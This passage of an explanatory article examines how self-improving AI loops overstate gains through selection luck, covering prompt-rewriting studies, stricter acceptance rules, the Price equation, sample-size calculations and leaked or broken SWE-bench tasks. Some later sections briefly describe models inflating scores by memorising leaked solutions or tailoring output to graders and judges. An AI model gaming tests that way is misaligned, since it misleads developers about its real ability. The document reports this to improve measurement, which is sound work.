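The loop keeps D and reports a gain of 3 points. The rewrites' true scores average 56.5, so revising the incumbent made it 3.5 points worse on average. Choosing D instead of an average rewrite gained 5.5 points, so the real gain is 2 points. The remaining point of the reported gain is luck, because D's score is 4 points too high and the incumbent's was only 3 points too high.

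Rejecting every rewrite is also a form of selection. If D had scored 62 on the selection set, the loop would have kept the incumbent and avoided the 3.5-point loss from an average rewrite.

Real gains can accumulate from round to round, but luck does not, because the luck in each new incumbent's score replaces the luck in the old one's. The reported gain over a whole run therefore exceeds the real gain by the luck in the last incumbent's score minus the luck in the first one's. Testing those two systems on held-out data removes this luck from the measured gain. To divide the real gain into selection and improvement, researchers also need to run held-out tests on the rewrites that the loop rejected.

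### Testing every rewrite on held-out questions

Hu and Tang did this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers by purpose (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model was given four of its mistakes and wrote four rewrites of the instruction. The loop used 256 selection questions to choose between them, and the researchers also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions.

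On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first round's rewrites beat the original sentence. In later rounds across all tasks, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the currently selected sentence, depending on the model and task. The average effect of these later rewrites ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites made little difference.

The Qwen2.5 loops on TREC gained about as much after the first round as during it. Later rewrites were harmful on average, so the later gains came from rejecting many bad rewrites and keeping the rare good ones.

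Hu and Tang's model of the errors helps explain why this is difficult with few questions. It divides each rewrite's measured gain over the incumbent into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The shared error, which includes the luck in the incumbent's score, can't change which rewrite ranks first, but it can change whether that rewrite beats the incumbent. Individual errors can change both.

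For example, in a pilot study of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Suppose the loop uses 16 questions for selection and each rewrite's own measurement error has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, a plausible value for these tasks. On average, the top-scoring of four rewrites then scores 9.3 points above the average rewrite, but only 5.7 of those points are real. It therefore appears almost level with the incumbent but is actually 3.7 points worse. A loop that accepts any apparent gain will accept close to half of such winners.

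When the researchers chose each round's best rewrite on 16 of the held-out questions and scored it on others, its real lead over the average rewrite was 1 to 51% of its measured lead. The model predicts a very low share when the rewrites' true effects hardly differ. On Banking77 with a 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, those effects had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

### The pre-registered study

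Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses before starting a larger study. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each rule and size of selection set. Each run lasted 20 rounds, and they measured held-out accuracy on a new set of 600 questions. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so changing the size of the selection set changed only the scoring.

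The table covers the loops that accepted any apparent gain. The excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and all figures are averages in percentage points.

| Model size and task | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
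| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points in loops with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points in loops with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The reported gain for the 16-question loops on Banking77 averaged 12.5 points, but their accuracy on held-out questions ended slightly below that of the one-sentence instruction.

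The larger selection set also produced better systems on TREC, but no improvement was detectable on GSM8K. The loops gained nothing on Banking77 with either size, and a more accurate test can't help much if there are hardly any good rewrites to find.

The error model predicted the luck in first-round acceptances well on average. With 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. The predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. On Banking77, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, although the observed figure is based on only four acceptances.

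The one-sentence instructions left plenty of room for improvement, so Hu and Tang also tried a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a competent starting instruction. On TREC, only 5% of its rewrites helped. Over eight runs with 16 questions, the average reported gain was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6. They added four of the eight runs after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat their combined significance tests as exploratory.

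### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also examined two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions instead of a single incumbent and returns the one with the best selection score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and then searches among them.

| Optimizer and task | Selection questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
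| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA figures come from runs limited to 2,250 evaluations, each a test of one instruction on one question. GEPA could build a pool of 91 instructions with 16 selection questions, but only nine with 256. The larger selection set made its reported scores more accurate but left fewer evaluations for finding new instructions, and its held-out gains did not differ significantly between the two sizes.

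MIPROv2 gives a cleaner measurement of selection. On TREC, it had the same 16 proposed instructions with either selection set, so the larger set's 5.6-point advantage in held-out gain came from searching and choosing more accurately, not from better proposals. The advantage appeared in all five pairs of runs.

Starting GEPA from one of its own best programs made its reported gains even less reliable. With 16 selection questions, the reported gain was 25 points on both tasks, but the real gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

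### When a lucky incumbent is hard to beat

After the invented round above, the new incumbent has a true score of 62 and a measured score of 66. Suppose the next round produces a rewrite with a true score of 64 and no luck, so it also measures 64 on the same questions. The loop rejects it because 64 is below 66, even though it is a real improvement of 2 points.

The result could be different if the rewrite were only a small edit, because it might still correctly answer the questions the incumbent got right by luck, score 68 and win. The incumbent's luck is an obstacle to its rewrites only to the extent that they don't share it. Hu and Tang call this obstacle lock-in.

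Their results are consistent with lock-in but don't prove it. When a new version replaced an incumbent that had already won a round, the score on 16 questions overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average. The model for fresh questions predicted 9.7 points. We would expect a smaller overstatement if the old incumbent's luck cancelled some of the new one's.

Lock-in may also have made the loops miss real gains. In runs with 256 selection questions, the share of rewrites that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. Of all rewrites from those later rounds, 16% scored higher than the incumbent on held-out questions. But only 2.3% scored higher by more than 1.8 points, roughly the standard error of the held-out comparison, so many of the apparent missed gains may be noise.

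Using new selection questions in every round would prevent a lucky score from an earlier round from blocking a good rewrite, but it also gives bad rewrites another chance to be accepted by luck. Hu and Tang compared the two approaches on TREC with 64 questions and three runs of each. Loops with fresh questions accepted 33 changes, of which 39% were harmful, while loops that reused their questions accepted 16, of which 25% were harmful. The fresh-question loops gained 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the loops that reused questions. Three runs are too few to establish which approach is better, and the fresh-question loops also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

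### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to consult the same held-out data many times, which they called the reusable holdout. The researcher can use one set of data freely, while a program controls access to a second set, the holdout. In a self-improvement loop, the program would compare a candidate's scores on the two sets:

- If the scores are close, the program returns the score from the freely used set. The loop learns almost nothing new about the holdout questions.
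- If the scores are far apart, the program returns the holdout score with a small random error added. This uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the researcher needs a new holdout.

For example, a candidate might score 75% on the free questions and 74% on the holdout. If the program allows a difference of 3 points, it returns 75%. If the candidate scores 85% on the free questions instead, the program returns about 74%, and the researcher learns that most of the apparent gain does not carry over. The program also varies the allowed difference slightly at random, so that which score it returns reveals less about the holdout.

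The reusable holdout limits overfitting by limiting how much information leaks from the holdout set, but the set must be large. With only 16 questions, one answer changes the score by 6 points, and enough added noise to hide a change of that size would also hide most real improvements. Hu and Tang did not include it in their experiments.

### PACE

Another approach is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares accepting every apparent gain with a researcher who runs many experiments and publishes whatever looks good. Standard corrections for repeated tests need to know the number of tests in advance, which an open-ended loop doesn't. PACE instead treats each acceptance as a betting game:

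1. Test the candidate and the incumbent on the same questions, one at a time, and ignore questions that both get right or both get wrong.
2. Start with a stake of 1 and bet half of the current stake on the candidate at each remaining question. If only the candidate is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the questions run out first, reject it.

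Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5 multiplied by itself eight times is 25.6. After one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE can therefore check the stake after every question without raising the chance of a false acceptance above 5%. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five of them on average.

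ZayxShawn tested PACE with small Qwen models on GSM8K, using 40 questions for selection and another 120 to check each decision. The starting instruction included a harmful sentence so that removing it would produce a large, known gain. Loops that accepted any apparent gain made about three changes per run, 30 to 42% of which did not help on the 120 questions. PACE made only the useful change. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with the same 57-point gain. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the simpler rule 54, but the simpler rule's results varied so much across five runs that the difference may be due to chance.

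An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in this experiment, but PACE had the advantage of being able to stop early. With the smaller model, PACE used 18% fewer evaluations than the loop that accepted any gain.

### Stricter rules over a whole run

Hu and Tang tested PACE and other rules on single decisions with fresh questions. The figures are the average real change in accuracy per decision, in percentage points:

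| Rule | 16 questions | 128 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept any apparent gain | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Choose on half the questions, confirm on the rest | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Set the threshold from a pilot study | +0.28 | +0.66 |
| Choose with perfect knowledge | +1.40 | +1.61 |

The pilot-study rule estimates how good a typical rewrite is and how much rewrites differ. If most are harmful, it demands a larger measured gain. With independent errors, the threshold is:

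threshold = −average true effect × error variance / variance of true effects

In the TREC example, the average effect was −9.4 points and the variance of true effects was about 50. With an error variance of 62, a rewrite would have to score nearly 12 points above the incumbent before its expected true effect was positive. On 16 questions, that means two more correct answers.

With 16 questions, the simple rule of accepting any gain in score led to a loss on average. The stricter rules avoided that loss, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but they did not improve the results of whole runs in the pre-registered study. With 16 questions, runs using the pilot-study rule ended 2.1 points below runs using the simple rule on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). Runs that chose changes on half the questions and confirmed them on the rest ended 1.6 points below the simple-rule runs, a difference that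 could be due to chance.

Using a standard significance test lowered scores much more on TREC, where the loops that used it ended 7.4 points below the simple rule with the smaller model and 12.3 points below it with the larger one. These loops accepted only three changes in 16 runs, compared with 41 under the simple rule. Most early rewrites on TREC were real improvements, but 16 questions were too few to provide strong enough evidence for them.

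PACE did well in ZayxShawn's experiment because that loop contained one very large improvement, which even a strict rule could detect. Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions, so their whole-run results don't rule out that it would help. Those results do suggest that preventing false acceptances isn't enough if a rule also prevents small improvements from accumulating. The simple rule may already become stricter after the first few rounds, because an incumbent's lucky score is harder to beat.

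### Checking the result with 64 questions

Even if a stricter rule doesn't produce a better system, developers can still correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang took the first instruction and the instruction in use after 19 rounds, and scored both on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used with 16 selection questions.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, and the typical error was 15.5 points. The 64-question audit removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking each accepted gain required no new questions and removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points.

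An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. Doubling the audit to 128 questions reduced the error to 4.4 points. Measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

### Do later rounds build on earlier ones?

If a loop produces a better system after 100 attempts, its later attempts may have built on earlier successes, or it may simply have had many chances to find a good system. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing two methods that make the same number of attempts, one that starts from previous winners and one that makes each attempt independently.

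Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, did this for equation discovery, in which a language model proposes formulas to fit data. Each method made 100 calls to the same model on each of 25 problems, with three runs per problem. The solved runs are those whose formula was almost exactly right on data outside the range used for fitting:

| Method | Median error | Runs solved, out of 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
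| Independent proposals | 0.049 | 16 |
| Proposals based on earlier winners | 0.045 | 16 |
| Instructions to combine several winners | 0.200 | 11 |

Showing the model earlier winners did not produce more solutions than starting afresh. The quality of a run's first proposals also predicted whether it would succeed. When one successful and one unsuccessful run were picked at random, the successful run had the better first proposals about 96% of the time.

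But the proposals did contain parts worth reusing. Li's own method collected the terms from all 100 independent formulas and used an ordinary search program to find the best combination. It solved 50 of the 75 runs without further calls to the language model. Li had designed the method on these problems, which favours it, but it also outperformed published methods on a separate benchmark. Repeating the process for four more generations added almost nothing, with 50, 47, 51, 51 and 51 runs solved across the five generations.

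### Changing the harness or trying again

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for programs that revise an agent's harness. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer tasks, and allowed each method five attempts per task. The results are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three models, with and without giving the methods information about whether an attempt had passed the task's tests.

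| Method | Without test results | With test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The 82.0% is the share of tasks for which at least one of five attempts passed, with the tests identifying the successful one. A user with a new task and no tests couldn't do this, so the 82.0% is not the score of a better agent. When the model had to choose between its own attempts without test results, five attempts still did better than a single attempt with a revised harness.

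Comparing single attempts is the fairest way to tell whether the revised harness is itself better. When test results guided the revision, the new harness solved 69.7% of tasks and the original solved 67.6%. Some of this small gain may be luck, because the researchers developed and tested the harness on the same tasks. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the evolving harness solved 79.0% of tasks, fewer than the original harness solved with five attempts.

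The result was different for long games. Revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and by 11% on EdgeBench games. Wang and colleagues suggest that these games suit harness revision because they are difficult, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback. In such cases, an agent may learn something in one attempt that it can use in the next.

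### Revising without choosing by score

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes benchmark scores from the loop. An agent edits its own tools and instructions, but not the underlying model, and the edited agent makes the next edit after reading records of earlier ones. The researchers ran two lineages for ten generations and tested only the last agent in each. Since they didn't pick the highest-scoring agents, the winner's curse can't explain the gains.

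They also tested a version in which the original agent made all the edits. Each lineage still inherited the edited code, but the editor never improved. On 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average percentages solved were:

| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Edited agent makes the next edit | 76.2 | 86.7 |

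The improving editor did better by 1.7 and 2.9 points, or four and seven more successes among the 240 results from two agents. If the paired agents gave different results on 15% of tasks, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Both versions inherited earlier edits, so this comparison can't show whether ten successive edits are better than ten separate attempts to improve the original agent.

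*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines changes to an agent instead of choosing one changed version. In each generation, the system makes several separate changes to the same parent, reads the changed programs, and builds one new agent from the changes it judges to fit together. It checks that the new agent runs, but doesn't test how well the agent solves benchmark tasks.

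On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent's success rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that used benchmark scores to guide their search reached 86.7% and 88.3%, or about one and two more tasks. Much of the gain was therefore possible without choosing agents by score. But the system still selected changes by judging their code, so the result doesn't measure improvement without any selection. It also relied on checks for working programs, and performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed some of them.

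### The best system may not be the best parent

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that changes its own program and keeps an archive of earlier versions. It tests each new version on a coding benchmark and uses performance to help choose which version to modify next. A version that isn't currently the best can still produce later ones.

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it combines the performance of all the agents in a lineage to estimate the original agent's potential for further improvement. It does this because the highest-scoring agent may not have the best descendants.

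Suppose a developer can choose one of two agents as a parent, and knows their true scores and the average scores of their descendants:

| Agent | Score now | Average score of descendants | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| Q | 66 | 74 | 8 |

Q is the better parent, even though P is the better agent to use now. The two agents average 68 now, and their average gain is 4.5 points. Choosing P adds 2 points of selection to that average gain, but the cross term is −3.5 because P improves less than average, so P's descendants end 3 points above 68. Choosing Q subtracts 2 points of selection, but the cross term is +3.5 because Q improves more than average, so Q's descendants end 6 points above 68.

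A developer doesn't know the descendants' scores before creating and testing them. Estimates based on only a few descendants can be too high by chance, so choosing the parent with the best estimate creates another winner's curse. The developer should also retest the parent on fresh questions, because luck in its old score can produce a false cross term.

In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%. The difference equals one task out of 60, which is too small to show that choosing parents by their descendants' performance produced a better agent.

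## Testing whether the two effects can be separated

Suppose the developer in the four-system example keeps D and tests it again, and D happens to score 70 instead of 72. The Price equation divides the result exactly into 6 points of selection and −2 points of improvement, even though the developer changed nothing about D. The two parts always add up to the total because the equation only rearranges the scores. A developer needs further assumptions or an experiment to claim that selection or training caused part of a gain.

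### Why an exact sum need not show causes

Biologists have argued for years about whether the two effects can be separated. *Price's equation made clear* presents the equation as a simple and very general summary of evolutionary change, with possible uses outside biology. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that this generality has a drawback, because the terms lose their meaning unless restrictive assumptions hold.

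Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, explains the problem by deriving a family of similar equations, each of which assumes a different statistical model of how a trait affects the number of offspring. All of them are exact for any data, so a researcher can't use exactness to determine which one describes the real process.

His criticism applies most directly when researchers rewrite the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance and then read the slope as the effect of a gene. In one of his examples, an organism's expected number of offspring is twice the square of its "dose" of certain genes, which can be 0, ½ or 1. The slope is 1 in a population with only doses of 0 and ½, and 3 in a population with only doses of ½ and 1, even though the genes work the same way in both. A developer who keeps only the top system has a similar problem, since whether a system with a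 score of 68 is kept depends on the other systems in the batch.

Complete data don't solve this problem. Suppose one organism has a gene and two offspring, and another has neither the gene nor any offspring. The equation gives an exact slope of 2, but two organisms can't show whether the gene made any difference. Similarly, a developer with perfect records of one batch can calculate how the gain in that batch divides between selection and improvement, but needs ordinary statistics to say anything about the next batch. Van Veelen would have the developer choose a statistical model that fits the data and check that there are enough data to trust it.

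Okasha and Otsuka ask in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* what would justify interpreting the parts as causes. One obstacle is that a trait can correlate with success without causing it. If the developer kept D because it was the cheapest to run, the selection part would still be 6 points, even though D's score did not affect the choice.

The cross term is another obstacle. Okasha and Otsuka measure the difference each process made by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. Without training, the final score would have been 72 instead of 74, so training made a difference of 2 points. Without selection, all four systems would have counted equally and the final score would have been 70.25, so selection made a difference of 3.75 points. Together these differences come to 5.75 points, which is 2.25 short of the whole gain of 8. This shortfall is the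 cross term, and the two differences add up to the whole gain only when it is zero.

This reasoning assumes that being chosen doesn't change how much a system improves. A developer who gives the favourite better data or more computing power breaks that assumption. The reasoning also needs a value for the gain of each dropped system, which nobody trained. Price set these gains to zero, which would make the difference due to selection 7.5 points. The difference is 6 points if we assume the dropped systems would have gained as much as D, and 3.75 if we use the gains they would actually have made. Okasha and Otsuka consider the last choice the right one for causal analysis, but nobody can observe those gains without training the systems.

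Economists have the same difficulty when they compare wages. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the Price equation and the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard method for studying pay gaps, both follow from one rule for the change in a product:

change in (b × x) = b × change in x + new x × change in b

Suppose one group averages 10 years of education and earns $2,000 for each of those years, while another averages 12 years and earns $2,500 for each. Their average incomes are $20,000 and $30,000. At the first group's rate, the two extra years account for $4,000 of the gap and the difference in rates accounts for $6,000. At the second group's rate, the extra years and the difference in rates account for $5,000 each. Economists often care most about the part due to rates because it may include discrimination, but its size also depends on which other differences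 between the groups they measured.

Frank argues that the algebra has no causal meaning until someone chooses what to hold fixed. He sees no way to settle the dispute between researchers who want to isolate one force and those who think that doing so misrepresents the system. But the choice is easy to state. The claims "selection added 6 points" and "selection added 3.75 points" can both be correct, because the first is a causal claim about untrained systems and the second is about trained systems.

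### The four-cell experiment

A developer can do more than imagine the missing cases. The experiment combines two ways of choosing a system, at random or by taking the best, with two treatments, training or no training. In the four-system example, the average true scores are:

| | No training | Training | Gain from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 66 | 70.25 | 4.25 |
| Best choice | 72 | 74 | 2 |
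| Gain from choosing | 6 | 3.75 | |

The right-hand column gives the improvement effect for an average system and for the winner. The bottom row gives the selection effect before and after training. The interaction is the same cross term as before, which the developer has now measured. It is the difference between the two gains from training, 2 − 4.25 = −2.25, and the difference between the two gains from selection is the same.

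With real systems, the experiment would go as follows:

1. Make the candidates, score them on the selection set and note the winner.
2. Draw several candidates at random from the whole batch. The winner must have the same chance of being drawn as any other candidate, or the random group will be too weak.
3. Make two copies of the winner and of every system drawn. Train one copy of each with the same recipe, data and amount of computation, and leave the other unchanged.
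4. Test all the copies on the same fresh questions.

Giving every system the same training ensures that being chosen doesn't affect the gain. Systems drawn at random differ from the rest only by chance.

One random system isn't enough to estimate the interaction. In the example, it could be A, which gains 6 points, or D, which gains 2, so the estimate could be anywhere from −4 to 0. The gains have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If gains varied that much in a large batch, the developer would have to train nine random systems to reduce the standard error of the average gain to half a point. The developer also has to train the winner several times with different seeds. If the winner is trained three times, the experiment takes 12 training runs, compared with one for a developer who only wanted a good model.

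It also describes only one winner. D may have gained little because strong systems have less left to learn, or because of something peculiar to D. The developer would have to repeat the experiment with new batches to find out how best-scoring systems usually respond to training. This is more feasible with smaller models, though the interaction may differ in larger ones.

The answer matters in practice because developers commonly build reasoning models by fine-tuning on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning. Teams often work on the two stages separately and pass on the model that scores best after fine-tuning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) questions whether that model will also be the best after reinforcement learning, and warns that gains from fine-tuning may not carry over. The researchers varied the amount of data, the training settings and the choice of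 examples in fine-tuning, then looked at how the models did after reinforcement learning. A developer who applies reinforcement learning only to the top-scoring model can't tell whether another would have ended up better.

### How many questions the experiment needs

A test can miss a real effect because of noise. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a paired comparison of two systems, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can detect with this power, at the usual 5% significance level:

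smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × sqrt(q / n)

Here q is again the share of questions on which only one of the systems is right, and n is the number of questions. Rearranged for a difference of 1 point and a q of 15%, it gives:

n = 2.80² × 0.15 / 0.01² ≈ 11,800

An earlier calculation showed that 5,800 questions narrow the 95% interval to one point either way. A test with that many questions would detect a true difference of one point only about half the time.

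The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two gains, each with its own error. If each gain comes from one pair of systems and the errors are unrelated, the variance doubles, and detecting an interaction of 1 point takes about 23,600 questions. Averaging over several random systems reduces this number, as does any error the two gains share.

Few benchmarks are that large. Assuming again that systems differ on 15% of questions, these are the smallest effects that some of the benchmarks mentioned so far can detect with 80% power:

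| Benchmark | Questions | Difference between two systems | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The figures for DROP are too optimistic, because many of its questions share a passage.

The effects in the four-system example are larger than 1 point, so they are easier to detect. Detecting the 6 points from choosing D takes about 330 questions, detecting D's gain of 2 points takes about 2,900, and detecting the interaction of −2.25 points takes about 4,700. With 500 questions, a test would detect that interaction only about 15% of the time.

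Pairing has already reduced these numbers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as Miller's unpaired formula requires.

Detecting a difference of a given size takes even fewer questions when the systems rarely disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a benchmark in twelve languages, reports that its five best fine-tuned systems differed on an average of only 3.6% of questions. Even so, with 322 questions and a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest detectable difference was 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between the five systems, 2.8 points. The benchmark has only about 26 questions in each language, so its developers chose not to rank systems by language.

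Repeated runs can partly replace new questions when the systems are closely related. Wang found the ratio of question error to answer error for two such models on SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, a developer could detect a 1-point difference with the existing 500 tasks, but would have to run each system on every task more than 60 times.

All these numbers are minimums, because they account only for the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, not the differences between training runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

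Finding no significant interaction on 500 questions doesn't show that selection and improvement are separate, because the interaction could still be several points. To argue that it is negligible, the developer should decide before the experiment how large an interaction would matter, perhaps 1 point, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses tests of this kind, and also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be a false alarm.

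### Errors that repeat on new questions

Testing a model on fresh questions removes the effect of luck on its score, but not every source of error. If part of a benchmark is faulty or has leaked into the training data, new questions from the same source will usually have the same problem.

Suppose a model solves 70% of the 500 tasks in a benchmark. The developer trains it further on data that happen to include the solutions to 50 of the tasks. The model memorises those and learns nothing else, and its score rises to 73%. Both halves of a random split of the benchmark will show a gain of about 3 points, and running the test again will give the same result. In the four-cell experiment, the 3 points appear as improvement. If instead one of several candidates had seen the solutions before the experiment began, choosing it would look like successful selection. A larger benchmark with the same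 share of leaked tasks would narrow the confidence interval but leave the error in place.

SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects, has this problem. The model must fix a fault in the code without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task to draw out what they remembered. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

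The company also examined 138 of the 500 tasks. Its o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions. For example, one task required the function name `get_annotation`, which its description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

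When a benchmark's tests check for details that the task description omits, leaked information can raise a model's score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a required setting that was missing from the description and connected it with a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, compared with a correction for luck of 0.9 points at the top of the same leaderboard.

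OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software work. The audit gives good reason to doubt the scores, but it doesn't measure how much of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months came from leaks. The reviewers also chose tasks that a model often failed, so they were less likely to find tests that accept wrong answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

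OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

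These figures show that broken tasks can add to scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70% from those alone. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10 points from broken tasks, or between 8 and 14 points using the two reviews' own counts. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a model can guess what an unclear description meant. Others may be undeserved, because the flaw the engineers reported most often, in 9.4% of the benchmark, was tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass.

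Pairing doesn't cancel faulty grading either. If strict tests make 30% of the tasks impossible for everyone, a real gain of 2 points on the sound tasks shrinks to 1.4 on the whole benchmark. If one system is better at guessing what the tests check for, the fault favours that system each time.

Training aimed at the form of a test has a similar effect. A model can learn to format its answers as the marking program requires, or to write in the style that the judges prefer, and this will help it on every new question of the same kind, as it did for the model that Singh and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena data.

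Each fault needs its own check. The developer can check for leaks by writing new tasks after collecting the training data and keeping those tasks private. It can find gains that depend on the form of the test by asking the same questions in another layout or using a different benchmark of the same skill. To find grading faults, people have to read the tests and the answers. If the developer has kept the answers from all four cells, it can regrade them with corrected tests and see whether the effects change, without running the models again.

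### When the developer hides the candidates

An outsider usually sees the scores of a new model and the one it replaces. The developer may not reveal how many versions it tried, as happened with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, or which earlier system each version came from.

In the setting of the eight fine-tuned models, where true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and errors one of 2.05, suppose that a developer makes several new versions of an old model and publishes only the best. It reports a gain of 4.1 points. We assume that the old model's score contains no luck from selection. The hidden number of versions then determines how much of the gain to expect from each source:

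| Versions tested | Luck | Selection | Average improvement over the old model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −1.8 |

The same published gain could come from a training method that adds 4 points or from one that usually makes the model worse. Choosing the highest-scoring version adds 0.8 points by luck alone when there are 2 versions, and 3.0 points when there are 30.

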